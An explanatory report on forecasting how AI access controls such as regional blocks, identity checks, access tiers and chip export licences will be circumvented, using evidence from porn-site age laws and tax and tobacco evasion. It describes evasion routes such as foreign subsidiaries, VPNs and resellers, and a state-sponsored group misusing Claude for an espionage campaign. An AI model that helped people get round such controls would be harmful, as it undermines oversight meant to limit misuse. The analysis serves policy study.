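# Predicting how AI access controls will be circumvented, from evidence on how people evade regulation

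## What AI access controls restrict, and what a forecast has to predict

An AI access control is any rule or technical measure that limits who may use an AI model or buy the chips that run it. Governments impose some controls and AI companies impose others on their customers, for reasons ranging from rivalry between states to protecting children. When a control excludes people, some stop, some continue by a forbidden route, and some switch to a product the control does not cover. A forecast of circumvention estimates how many people will respond in each way, how quickly, and what they will have to give up.

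### The controls in force in late 2026

Most users of an advanced model don't have a copy of it. The model runs on the provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests). The provider can therefore choose whose requests to answer.

A regional block makes that choice by country. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, publishes a list of supported countries, which includes neither Russia nor China. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) lists the three groups that the rule excludes: people physically in an unsupported region; companies registered there, together with their employees anywhere in the world; and companies elsewhere in which people or organisations from those regions hold a controlling stake. According to Anthropic's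 *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company added the ownership test in September 2025 because companies from those regions were still getting access despite the location rule, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The test extends the ban to any entity that firms headquartered in unsupported regions own by more than 50 per cent, directly or indirectly.

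A forecaster needs to date a change in the rules separately from a change in how strictly the company enforces them. In November 2026, several Russian outlets reported that a new ban would start on the 12th of that month. A revised usage policy took effect that day, but Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules, and Meduza found that the May and November lists of countries were identical. Enforcement may still have tightened, because users reported new identity prompts on 11 November.

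Those prompts belong to another kind of control, identity verification, which checks that a customer is who they claim to be. Banks have long done this under "know your customer" rules. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic asks only some users for verification, when they try to reach certain capabilities or during what it calls routine platform integrity checks. Access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can also lead to a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

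Access tiers reverse the usual default, so nobody gets the capability until the provider approves them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs such a scheme for computer security work. It introduced the scheme in *Trusted Access for Cyber* to give defenders stronger hacking-related capabilities while reducing misuse, and the programme is now called Daybreak. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI then weighs identity, trust, risk and intended use, and what it approves determines what the applicant can do. Providers differ in how widely they grant access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for wide release. OpenAI was meanwhile adding levels of verification, the highest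 of which unlocked a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks.

Some customers go through a reseller, an intermediary that buys access or chips and passes them on, with or without permission. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its own review and approval of services that give users direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported the rule in October.

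Governments control exports. The US Commerce Department has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the thresholds more than once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department also required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Chip controls differ in practice from all the provider's controls because the seller ships the chip once and cannot routinely see who uses it afterwards.

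### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All of these controls depend on someone who can refuse access. Nobody can do so once the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can then download the weights and run the model.

When a provider closes an account, nobody can use the service through that account, because the provider stops answering its requests. Someone who runs a downloaded model file sends no requests to the developer, so the developer can't cut them off this way. The developer can take the file off its own website, and a government can forbid companies to host it, but neither step deletes the copies on private machines or prevents their owners from making more. A provider can also add a safeguard to its service overnight, but people who have already downloaded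 a file can keep using the version without it.

Running an open-weight model still requires enough hardware, though. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of eighteen Nvidia H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own such a machine, but companies rent them out, and some offer open-weight models as a hosted service. Controls on chips or hosting companies can therefore make an open-weight model slower or more expensive to use, even though controls on another company's service don't affect it.

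### The vocabulary of a forecast

To see how the terms differ, consider a nineteen-year-old smoker in a town that raises the age for buying cigarettes from 18 to 21.

She may borrow an older friend's identity card and keep buying. This is circumvention, the continued use of a controlled product or service by someone the control targets. She may switch to nicotine pouches, which the town's rule doesn't cover. This is substitution. The corner shop may keep selling to her without asking her age. This is provider noncompliance, in which a supplier covered by the rule keeps operating without applying it. Or she may give up nicotine because of the rule, which is cessation.

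Leakage is the part of the targeted use that survives the control, whether through circumvention, substitution or provider noncompliance. If 100 nineteen-year-olds smoked before the change and 40 gave up because of it, leakage is 60 per cent, however the other 60 get their nicotine. A smoker who switches to pouches counts the same as one who keeps smoking, which is wrong for some aims. An AI substitute may also be less capable than the original. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the restricted model and the best one still freely available, and forecasters often state it in months. Woodward and Rogoyski give a July 2026 example measured in steps of an attack on a simulated company network. The complete attack takes 32 steps. They report that the leading American models, which the testers ran with safeguards switched off, completed an average of 28.5 steps, and Kimi K3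 completed 17.

Economists distinguish tax avoidance, which is lawful, from tax evasion, which breaks the rules. A saver who moves money into a tax-free pension account is avoiding tax, while a builder who leaves cash income off his tax return is evading it. A change in the rules can turn avoidance into evasion. When Anthropic's terms were based on location, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a supported country could present its use as avoidance, but under the ownership rule the same use became evasion. The penalty depends on who made the rule. A user who breaks a provider's terms mainly risks losing the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, provides for warnings, limits, suspension and termination. An exporter who breaks a licensing law can face prosecution.

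All of these terms assume that the forecaster knows whom the control targets, which can be hard to establish. Anthropic's regional policy contains no restriction by citizenship, but Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts right after uploading Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Some holders of Chinese passports passed the same check. Anthropic had not commented, and the cause of the closures was unclear. If the man in New Zealand regained access to Claude, a leakage count based on closed accounts would include him, but one based on the written rule would not, since his location alone did not exclude him. The two counts can differ widely, so a forecaster has to define the target group before giving a percentage.

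### How the purpose sets the quantity to predict

A leakage of 5 per cent can be a good result or a useless one, depending on what the control is for.

Some controls aim to keep a rival state's industry behind. Anthropic gave reasons of this sort for its ownership rule, saying that companies under the control of authoritarian governments could build applications that end up serving military and intelligence services, or could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). An industry needs computing power or model output in volume, so the important quantities are the total amount that gets through and the number of months the control delays the rival. A few hundred students who slip past a regional block hardly affect either. Substitution needs separate treatment because a customer who switches to the rival's own product brings it revenue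 and experience, which can undermine this aim more than a smuggled account would.

PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, named underage use among the pressures on model makers. To predict how well an ID check will keep minors out, a forecaster needs to estimate the share of children who will still use the service after the check is introduced. The forecast also has to cover where the others will go, because a fourteen-year-old who moves from a chatbot with safeguards for teenagers to one without them is no safer. It should also include the number of adults who will give up because they won't upload a passport.

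Where the aim is to stop a few dangerous users, averages mislead. Let *n* be the number of people who would do serious harm with a model and *p* the chance that any one of them gets past the control. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 50 such people and a 5 per cent chance each, the result is 92 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a method that works for one person often works for others. Successes therefore cluster, and the chance of at least one is lower for the same average *p*. The formula also gives everyone the same *p*, whereas the people who matter most may be much more skilled and persistent than the average evader. A forecast has to predict how the most capable of them fare, and a survey of ordinary users provides little evidence about that. A single group can attack many targets. Anthropic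 detected an espionage campaign in September 2025 and identified its operator, with high confidence, as a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the group targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them, with Claude doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

The same measure often serves several aims. Anthropic says its identity checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with legal obligations. A check could serve one of these aims well and another badly, and a single leakage figure would hide the difference.

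### Evidence from older controls

Direct evidence on AI access controls covers only a short period. Anthropic's ownership rule is little more than a year old, its identity screening began in April 2026, and OpenAI's rule on intermediaries has been in force for about two weeks. The companies have also made public little of what they know. EconoTimes noted that, as of 12 November, Anthropic had released no total for identity checks or account closures.

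Even a published total would leave the amount of evasion unknown, because people who evade a control try to hide it. Enforcers see only the evasion they catch, and nobody knows the detection rate, which is the share of all evasion that enforcers or journalists learn about. A provider that closed 10,000 evaders' accounts would have had 20,000 evaders if it caught half of them, and 200,000 if it caught one in twenty. Complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram are biased differently, towards users who lost an account, because they have a reason to post and undetected evaders have a reason not to.

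Researchers in other fields have studied evasion for decades. Tax authorities audit random samples of returns to find evasion that nobody had reported. Economists look for it in trade by comparing what one country records as exports with what its trading partner records as imports. Other researchers have followed smokers, drinkers and users of blocked websites from before a restriction to well after it. These studies measure rates, prices and delays, which the reports about AI accounts do not.

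The main doubt about using evidence from other regulated products, such as cigarettes, is that AI models differ from them. A smuggled carton of cigarettes gets used up, whereas one leaked copy of a model can supply any number of people indefinitely. Tobacco changes little from year to year, but AI models improve within months, so both the restricted model and its substitutes may have changed by the time a forecast falls due. Many of the buyers are also companies or states with staff and budgets for evading controls. Some differences make evasion harder. For example, an AI provider, unlike a tobacconist, can watch how its service is used and close an account months after the sale.

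The doubt therefore applies more to numbers than to mechanisms. The finding that people respond to the gain from evasion and the risk of getting caught could plausibly carry over to AI, but applying a percentage measured among smokers to software developers needs a separate argument. The doubt also applies more to some controls than to others. AI chips are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship and house, so the record of older trade controls fits them far better than it fits a file that anyone can copy.

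## Dividing the targeted use into four responses

Researchers have measured provider noncompliance, circumvention, substitution and cessation together for age checks on American pornography sites. Since January 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require these sites to verify that visitors are at least 18, for example from a government ID or credit card details. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing data from more than half a million devices to measure the laws' effects. Its percentages are specific to pornography, but a forecaster can use the same four categories for any control on an online service.

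Pornhub, the largest of the sites, blocked all visitors, including adults, in almost every state with a law. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, have a Czech parent company and kept operating without checking ages. Brown and colleagues suggest that doubt over whether a state can sue a foreign company may have influenced these decisions. Visitors could get past Pornhub's block with a virtual private network (VPN). The site determines where visitors are from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and a VPN replaces that address with one from somewhere else.

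### How the study separated the block from everything else

The data came from Comscore, which measures internet audiences. Its panel members install software that records which sites they visit and for how long. The study used data from 554,866 of their devices from January 2022 to December 2024. Comscore assigns each device to its owner's home area, whatever its IP address, so a Texan using a VPN still counts as a Texan. In traffic data sorted by IP address, that person would look like one visitor who left Pornhub in Texas and a new one who arrived somewhere else.

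Comparing use before and after a block would mix the block's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in those weeks. Economists often deal with this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose weekly use in a state with a new block falls from 10 minutes to 7, while use in states without one falls from 12 to 11. Use would probably have fallen by a minute anyway, so the estimated effect of the block is a fall of two minutes. The two groups can start at different levels, but *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method assumes both would have changed by the same amount without the block, and that people did not change their behaviour in anticipation of it.

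The states' blocks began on different dates, so Brown and colleagues treated each state as a separate experiment lasting 25 weeks (16 before the block, the week it began, and 8 after). They compared devices in that state only with devices in states that had no block during those weeks, because people in states with an earlier block might still have been adjusting. They then stacked the experiments into one data set and estimated an average effect. They could use 15 of the 25 states, because the others' blocks came too late to leave two months of data.

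Nobody can observe what would have happened without the blocks, but researchers can check whether the two groups' use changed in the same way beforehand. The changes were nearly the same. Before the blocks, the gap in time on Pornhub shifted by 0.05 minutes a week, compared with a later fall of 0.76 minutes. For all adult sites together, the earlier shift was 0.13 minutes, which could easily be chance but is a quarter of the later effect.

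The stacking may also have biased Brown and colleagues' estimates by an unknown amount. *Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (Wing, Freedman and Hollingsworth, 2024) shows that a basic stacked estimate can be biased because it weights the experiments differently for the blocked states than for the comparison states, and it derives weights that correct the problem. Brown and colleagues describe no such weights.

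### Where the time went

To divide the time among the four responses, Brown and colleagues classified each of the 25 most-used adult sites as complying if it restricted access in any way in states with a law, and as non-complying otherwise. Just before the blocks, use of these sites in the affected states averaged 4.68 minutes a week per device. The figure is low partly because two-thirds of the devices in the study never visited an adult site.

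Of the 4.68 minutes, 2.29 were on sites that ignored the law and 2.39 were on sites that complied, mostly Pornhub. In the second month after the blocks, time on complying sites had fallen by 0.98 minutes and time on noncomplying sites had risen by 0.49, so about half of the lost time had moved to noncomplying sites. The other half was no longer spent on any of the 25 sites.

| Response | Minutes a week per device | Share of all time on the 25 sites | Share of time on complying sites |
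|---|---|---|---|
| Provider noncompliance | 2.29 | 49% | not applicable |
| Circumvention | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Substitution | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Cessation | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

(Rounding keeps the percentages from adding up to exactly 100.)

So the blocks reduced total time on the 25 sites by about 10 per cent. Across all of the more than 200,000 adult sites in the data, time fell by 8 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 11 per cent.

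Time on Pornhub fell by 54 per cent, so anyone who measured only that site would have greatly overestimated how much the laws reduced viewing. An AI company that counts the accounts it has closed, or the traffic it has lost from a blocked country, has the same problem, because it can't tell users who gave up from those who moved to a competitor.

### How far to trust the division

The circumvention figure is the least certain. Comscore does not record whether a device is using a VPN, so Brown and colleagues inferred circumvention from the time that people in blocked states still spent on complying sites. That time includes visits by people who passed an age check legally, which was possible on some complying sites and, in Louisiana, on Pornhub. It also includes visits by people who opened Pornhub, saw the notice about the block and left.

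The researchers may also have assigned some devices to the wrong state, because Comscore's areas sometimes cross state borders. They repeated the analysis using only areas with more than 80 per cent of their population in one state. They describe the results as stable, and the fall across all adult sites stayed at about 8 per cent. But the fall in time on Pornhub grew from 54 to 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent of the original time instead of 46. Some of what looks like circumvention could therefore be people who never faced a block.

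The study may overestimate cessation. Comscore does not record private browsing, so the study would count anyone who began using private windows and a VPN at the same time as having stopped. Brown and colleagues think this is unlikely, since a private window does not get anyone past the block, and they found no rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that people choose for privacy. People may also have moved to pornography on social media, which the study does not class as adult sites. The estimated changes on TikTok, Reddit and X add up to less than half of the missing time, but these estimates are imprecise. Any such study can show only that people stopped using the products on the researcher's list.

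The panel also differs from the people a regulator would care about. Desktop computers make up 87 per cent of the devices, while Pornhub reports that about 92 per cent of its US visits come from mobile devices. More seriously, the laws aim to protect children, and the panel contains only adults. The indirect evidence on teenagers conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would also be hard to stop. Yet use fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, and children probably did some of the browsing on those computers. Brown and colleagues conclude that they can't say whether the laws affected minors more or less than adults.

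Finally, the study covers only about two months after each block. The fall across all adult sites was 0.21 minutes a week in the first four weeks and 0.50 in the next five, but these data can't show whether the effect grew further or faded over a year.

### The formula for the fall in use

The accounting reduces to a short formula:

fall in total use = *s* × *c*

Here *s* is the share of the targeted use that takes place at complying providers before the control, and *c* is the share of that use that stops. In the pornography study, *s* was 51 per cent and *c* was 21 per cent, and multiplying them gives a fall of about 10 per cent. If the target is everyone in the state, leakage is the remaining 90 per cent.

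The formula is true by definition, but it is useful because forecasters estimate *s* and *c* from different evidence. They can estimate *s* before a control starts, from market shares and a judgement about which providers will obey. For a rule that binds only American AI companies, *s* is at most those companies' share of the target group's AI use. Estimating *c* requires evidence about how easily users can get around the block, how good the alternatives are, and how much users want the service.

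Total use cannot fall by more than *s*. Even if every visitor to a complying site had given up pornography, total use would have fallen by only 51 per cent. A forecast that covers only VPNs and fake IDs can miss this limit, even though noncompliance was the largest of the four responses in the study.

Changing *s* can also change *c*. Suppose all 25 sites had complied, and visitors to the newly complying sites had behaved like Pornhub's. The 21 per cent of use that moved could not then have moved to another site in the group. If all that use had gone to VPNs, total use would have fallen by 21 per cent. If it had all stopped, total use would have fallen by 41 per cent. A forecaster who expects more providers to comply should therefore re-estimate *c* as well, and give a range.

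### Four outcomes to forecast

Depending on a control's purpose, a forecaster may have to predict how much use it prevents, how much capability people lose, how many months it delays them, or the chance that at least one determined actor gets around it.

**Use denied** is the fall that the formula above gives. It suits controls that aim to reduce an activity across a whole population. The forecaster has to choose whether to count users or amount of use, because the two shares can differ greatly. Brown and colleagues divided the devices that visited adult sites into three equal groups. The lightest group averaged 0.13 minutes a week and the heaviest 36.8. A control that stopped everyone in the lightest group and nobody else would stop a third of the users but only about 0.3 per cent of the use.

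**Capability lost** also counts the harm that a control does to people who switch to something worse. If *q* is the quality of the substitute as a fraction of the original, then

capability lost = share that stops + share that moves × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a regional block on a leading AI model causes 10 per cent of use to stop and 80 per cent to move to an open-weight model, while 10 per cent continues through circumvention. The block looks weak if measured by use denied, which is only 10 per cent. But if the open-weight model is 60 per cent as good, the capability lost is 10 + 80 × 0.4, or 42 per cent, which makes the block look fairly strong.

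Choosing *q* is difficult because it depends on the task, so a forecast of capability lost should name the task. In the simulated network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 completed about 60 per cent as many steps as the leading American models. An attacker who needs all 32 steps may get nothing from a model that stops at 17, in which case *q* is close to zero. For someone who wants help with a cover letter, *q* may be close to one.

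**Months of delay** measures how much later the target group obtains a given capability with the control than it would have without it. The group needs only one route to the capability, so the delay depends on the fastest one. Suppose a company could have a model's abilities today without the control. With the control, it will take nine months to find a reliable reseller, but an equally good open-weight model will appear in six. The delay is six months, and stricter checks on resellers would not lengthen it.

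Delay is often the most that a control can achieve. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that once someone has reached a given level of AI performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She says that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A control on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, will therefore lose its effect even if nobody evades it. Governments and companies can use the time before the capability spreads, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair weak systems or stockpile protective equipment, and the value of a six-month delay depends on what they do with it.

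Her argument does not apply in the same way to a control meant to keep a rival behind the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time. The frontier moves, so the control can keep having an effect as long as each new generation needs something the rival can't get. The forecaster should then predict how far behind the rival will be on a stated date.

**The chance that at least one actor gets through** follows from the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose ten groups want to misuse a model and each has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the control. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or just under 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. On average the control stops seven of the ten groups, a far better rate than the age-verification laws achieved, but it will almost certainly fail to keep them all out. To keep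 the chance of any success below 10 per cent, the control would have to reduce each group's chance to about 1 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to well-meaning people, such as scientists who must each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. In one example, each person has roughly a one-in-six chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about half.

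The figure of 97 per cent assumes that the attempts are independent. If all ten groups relied on the same method, the chance of at least one success would be 30 per cent. A forecaster who doesn't know how much the groups share should report a figure between the two.

Differences in skill raise the chance that at least one group succeeds. Suppose three of the ten groups are highly capable and have a 90 per cent chance each, while the other seven have about 4 per cent. The average is still 30 per cent, but if the groups act independently, the chance of at least one success is above 99.9 per cent. If the control stopped all seven weak groups, the chance would still be 99.9 per cent. *Who Should We Fear More* models biological risk with a few very powerful actors and many weak ones. It similarly finds that a powerful actor is the most likely source of an incident, unless causing harm takes so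 few steps that the weak ones can manage it too.

Getting access also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Their product is a rough estimate of expected yearly damage. An access control may reduce the number of attackers who have a strong model without changing how much damage each successful attack does.

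The number of attackers may be harder to estimate than their chance of success. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each quantity. The answers varied much more for the numbers of attackers and attempts, and for the damage, than for the probabilities. Part of the reason is that a probability, unlike a count, can't exceed one. A forecaster should therefore try several values of *n*. With *p* at 30 per cent and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 66 per cent for three actors and 97 per cent for ten.

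## Estimating evasion from its gain and its risk: evidence from taxes

How much an AI access control reduces use depends partly on how many excluded users decide that circumventing it is worth the trouble. Taxpayers face a similar decision about hiding income, and economists have studied it for half a century with far better data than anyone has on AI accounts. Much of that work builds on the model in Allingham and Sandmo's *Income tax evasion* (1972), in which hiding income is a gamble.

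### The taxpayer's gamble

Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, sets the model out in a few lines. A taxpayer earns *W*, owes tax on it at the rate *t*, and hides an amount *e*. If nobody finds out, she keeps

*Y* = (1 − *t*)*W* + *te*

If the tax authority finds the hidden income, she pays a higher rate on it, θ, which covers both the tax and the penalty. She then keeps

*Z* = (1 − *t*)*W* − (θ − *t*)*e*

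With *p* as the chance of detection, she chooses the *e* that gives her the highest expected utility:

(1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*) + *pU*(*Z*)

Here *U* measures how much an income is worth to her. In the model, she dislikes risk, so losing £1,000 would hurt her more than gaining £1,000 would please her.

She will hide at least some income whenever

*t* > *p*θ

A taxpayer hides income only if the tax she saves on a hidden pound exceeds what she can expect to pay on it. Her dislike of risk affects how much she hides but not whether she hides any, because hiding the first pound puts almost nothing at stake.

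Take a builder who earns £50,000, owes 30 per cent of it in tax, and would pay a penalty equal to the tax he evaded. That makes θ 60 per cent, so he will hide something if *p* is below one half. Working out how much requires a particular *U*. A common choice is the logarithm, under which every 1 per cent rise in income is worth the same to him. The best amount to hide is then

*e* = (1 − *t*)*W*(1 − 2*p*) / *t* = £35,000 × (1 − 2*p*) / 0.3

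up to the £50,000 that he earns.

| Chance of detection | Income the builder hides |
|---|---|
| 3% | £50,000 (all of it) |
| 35% | £35,000 |
| 40% | £23,300 |
| 45% | £11,700 |
| 50% or more | nothing |

Real tax authorities are mostly in the top row. *Why Do People Pay Taxes?* (Dhami, 2007) puts the average chance of an audit at 1 to 3 per cent and the penalty at 0.5 to 2 times the evaded tax. Even at the upper end of both ranges, evading a pound of tax gains 91 pence on average. On these numbers, the builder and almost everyone else should hide all their income, yet most people report most of it.

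Sandmo offers several explanations. People may think audits are much more common than they are. They may also fear the disgrace of getting caught or feel guilty about cheating, and then the tax saving has to outweigh those feelings as well as the expected penalty.

His other explanation is that the audit rate is the wrong value of *p* for most income. In most Western countries, employers report wages directly to the tax authority, which can check them against employees' tax returns without auditing anyone. An employee who leaves out part of her salary is almost certain to get caught, so *p* is close to 1. At the builder's tax and penalty rates, hiding £1,000 of salary would cost her £300 more than reporting it.

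### What happens when someone else reports the income

This kind of check is called third-party reporting, because someone other than the taxpayer sends the enforcer a record of the transaction. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied how much it matters in Denmark, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Auditors thoroughly checked a randomly chosen half and left the others alone. The random choice matters because tax authorities usually audit returns that look suspicious, and those would give too high an estimate of evasion. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

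The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts evasion at 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties reported and 37 per cent of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income. These figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2 per cent, with almost nine-tenths of the evasion in the 5 per cent of income that only the taxpayer reported. Kleven and colleagues also found that past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing to correct.

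The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has found the same pattern. According to its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), people misreport 1 per cent of income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. The rate is 6 per cent for income that third parties report without withholding tax, and 55 per cent for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as the profits of people who run their own business. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023) defines these rates as the amount people understated minus the amount they overstated, divided by what they should have reported.

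The rates come from tax returns for 2014 to 2016, and the projections for 2022 assume that behaviour has not changed since. These estimates are still the latest. Barry Johnson, who was the IRS's chief data officer when it published them, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency has delayed the update due in autumn 2025. The American and Danish rates are also not directly comparable, partly because the IRS adds an estimate of the income its auditors missed.

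Neither country assigned third-party reporting at random. People who want to hide income may choose to run cash businesses, so part of the difference between 1 and 55 per cent may reflect the kind of people in each group. If employers stopped reporting wages, misreporting would probably rise, but perhaps not to 55 per cent.

Value-added tax shows why some third parties keep honest records. A firm charges the tax on its sales and deducts the tax it has paid on its purchases. A business customer therefore wants an invoice, which makes it risky for the seller to hide the sale. A shopper can't deduct the tax, so has no such reason to ask for one. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested the effect of this paper trail in two randomised experiments with more than 400,000 Chilean firms. Announcing extra monitoring had less effect on transactions that already left a paper trail,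 which suggests that the trail had been deterring evasion. The extra monitoring also affected firms further up the supply chain, because a firm that expects an audit has more reason to record its purchases.

### How evasion grows with the gain

A forecaster also needs to know how evasion changes when the gain from it rises. In theory, evasion could rise or fall. A higher tax rate makes each hidden pound worth more, but it also leaves people poorer and so less willing to gamble. If the penalty is a multiple of the evaded tax, it rises with the gain. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, raising the builder's tax rate from 30 to 40 per cent would reduce his hidden income from £23,300 to £15,000.

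Early studies of American audits also produced conflicting results. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, report that one found an elasticity of evasion between 0.5 and 3, while another found that higher rates reduced evasion. Both relied mainly on differences in tax rates between people with different incomes, so they could not separate the effect of the rate from the effect of income.

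Fisman and Wei avoided this problem by comparing products instead of people. For each of 1,663 products, they measured the gap in 1998 between the value of exports to China that Hong Kong recorded and the value of imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. Without evasion or recording errors, there should be no gap. An importer who under-declares goods to Chinese customs creates one. Fisman and Wei then checked whether the gap was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes, counting tariffs plus value-added tax.

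The gap was about 3 per cent larger for each extra percentage point of tax. At that rate, raising the tax on a product from 30 to 40 per cent would cut the declared share of its true value by about a quarter.

Much of the evasion consisted of declaring one product as a similar one with a lower tax. In 1996, for example, the highest and lowest tax rates within a narrow class of furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap was 64 per cent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least. In 1997 China introduced uniform rates for furniture, which left little reason to mislabel it, and that difference shrank to about 3 per cent.

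The effect of taxes on evasion also varied with the tax rate. It was small at low rates, much stronger above the median rate of 34 per cent, and weaker again at the highest rates. Fisman and Wei suggest that evading may have a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only when the saving is large enough. A forecaster who assumes that evasion rises steadily with the gain could therefore miss a sudden increase.

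These data show how evasion changes with the tax, but not how much evasion there is. On average, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded direct exports to China, which would imply negative evasion. This is probably because Chinese customs counted some goods from elsewhere, including Taiwan, as coming from Hong Kong. Such errors make the total gap unusable as an evasion rate, but they should not distort the comparison between products, because the same tax applies whether the goods come directly or pass through Hong Kong.

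People also rely more on intermediaries as the gain from evasion rises. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005), in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, found that exporters sent a larger share of goods to China through Hong Kong when Chinese tariffs on those goods were higher, even though the detour brought no legal tax advantage. Their explanation is that some trading hubs make evasion easier. An intermediary can also spread the fixed cost of evasion over many customers.

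Researchers can also measure cigarette tax evasion without relying on what people admit. American cities and states often require a stamp on each pack as proof that the local tax was paid. In *The Micro-geography of Tax Avoidance*, Merriman (2010) examined a random sample of littered packs in Chicago and found that three-quarters lacked the city's stamp. According to Newswise's *Litter Study Shows Chicago Misses 75 Percent of Cigarette Taxes*, the researchers collected the packs in July 2007, when taxes came to $4.05 a pack in Chicago and $1.37 outside the surrounding county. Merriman estimates that this $2.68 difference reduced the probability of a Chicago stamp by almost 60 per cent, and that each extra mile from the border with a lower-tax state raised the probability by about 1 per cent. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, reports from the same study that 29 per cent of the packs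 came from Indiana, more than came from Chicago.

A missing stamp does not prove that anyone broke the law, since a commuter may have bought the cigarettes near work. Smokers who litter may also differ from other smokers. But smokers did not know anyone would study their packs, so they had no reason to hide the evidence.

Wang, Merriman and Chaloupka (2016), in *Relative Tax Rates, Proximity and Cigarette Tax Noncompliance*, collected littered cigarette packs in 132 American communities and found an average noncompliance rate of 21 per cent, with individual communities ranging from zero to 100. The rate in the Chicago study was more than three times that average, so it would have been a poor starting point for forecasting evasion elsewhere. The financial incentive was the most important explanation for the differences between communities.

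Chernick and Merriman (2013), in *Using Littered Pack Data to Estimate Cigarette Tax Avoidance in NYC*, sampled littered packs once before and three times after a state tax rise in June 2008. The share with no stamp at all rose from 15 to 24 per cent. Avoidance was particularly high in poor neighbourhoods and in those relatively close to a Native American reservation. The estimate compares one city before and after the tax rise, so other changes in those months may have contributed to the increase.

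### Bunching below a threshold

Many rules apply only above a size threshold, and people can respond by staying just below it. Economists call the resulting cluster "bunching" and use its size to estimate how strongly people respond.

Suppose a country taxes income at 20 per cent up to £50,000 and at 40 per cent above that. Away from the threshold, about 1,000 people report an income in each £1,000 band. The band just below £50,000 contains 3,000. Without the higher rate, the extra 2,000 people would presumably have filled the two bands above the threshold. The person who moved furthest therefore reduced her reported income by about £2,000, or 4 per cent. The higher rate cut what she could keep of each extra pound from 80p to 60p, a fall of 25 per cent. Dividing 4 by 25 gives an elasticity of 0.16, which means that a 1 per cent fall in what people keep of each extra pound reduces reported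 income by 0.16 per cent.

The calculation depends on a good estimate of how many people would have been in each band without the threshold. Round numbers are a common source of error, because people often earn or report exactly £50,000 for reasons unrelated to tax. Bunching also doesn't show how people got below the threshold. They may have worked less, paid more into a pension or left something off the return. Kleven and colleagues used thresholds in the Danish tax schedule to separate these responses. They found that higher tax rates increased evasion of self-reported income, but by much less than they increased legal avoidance and other changes in behaviour.

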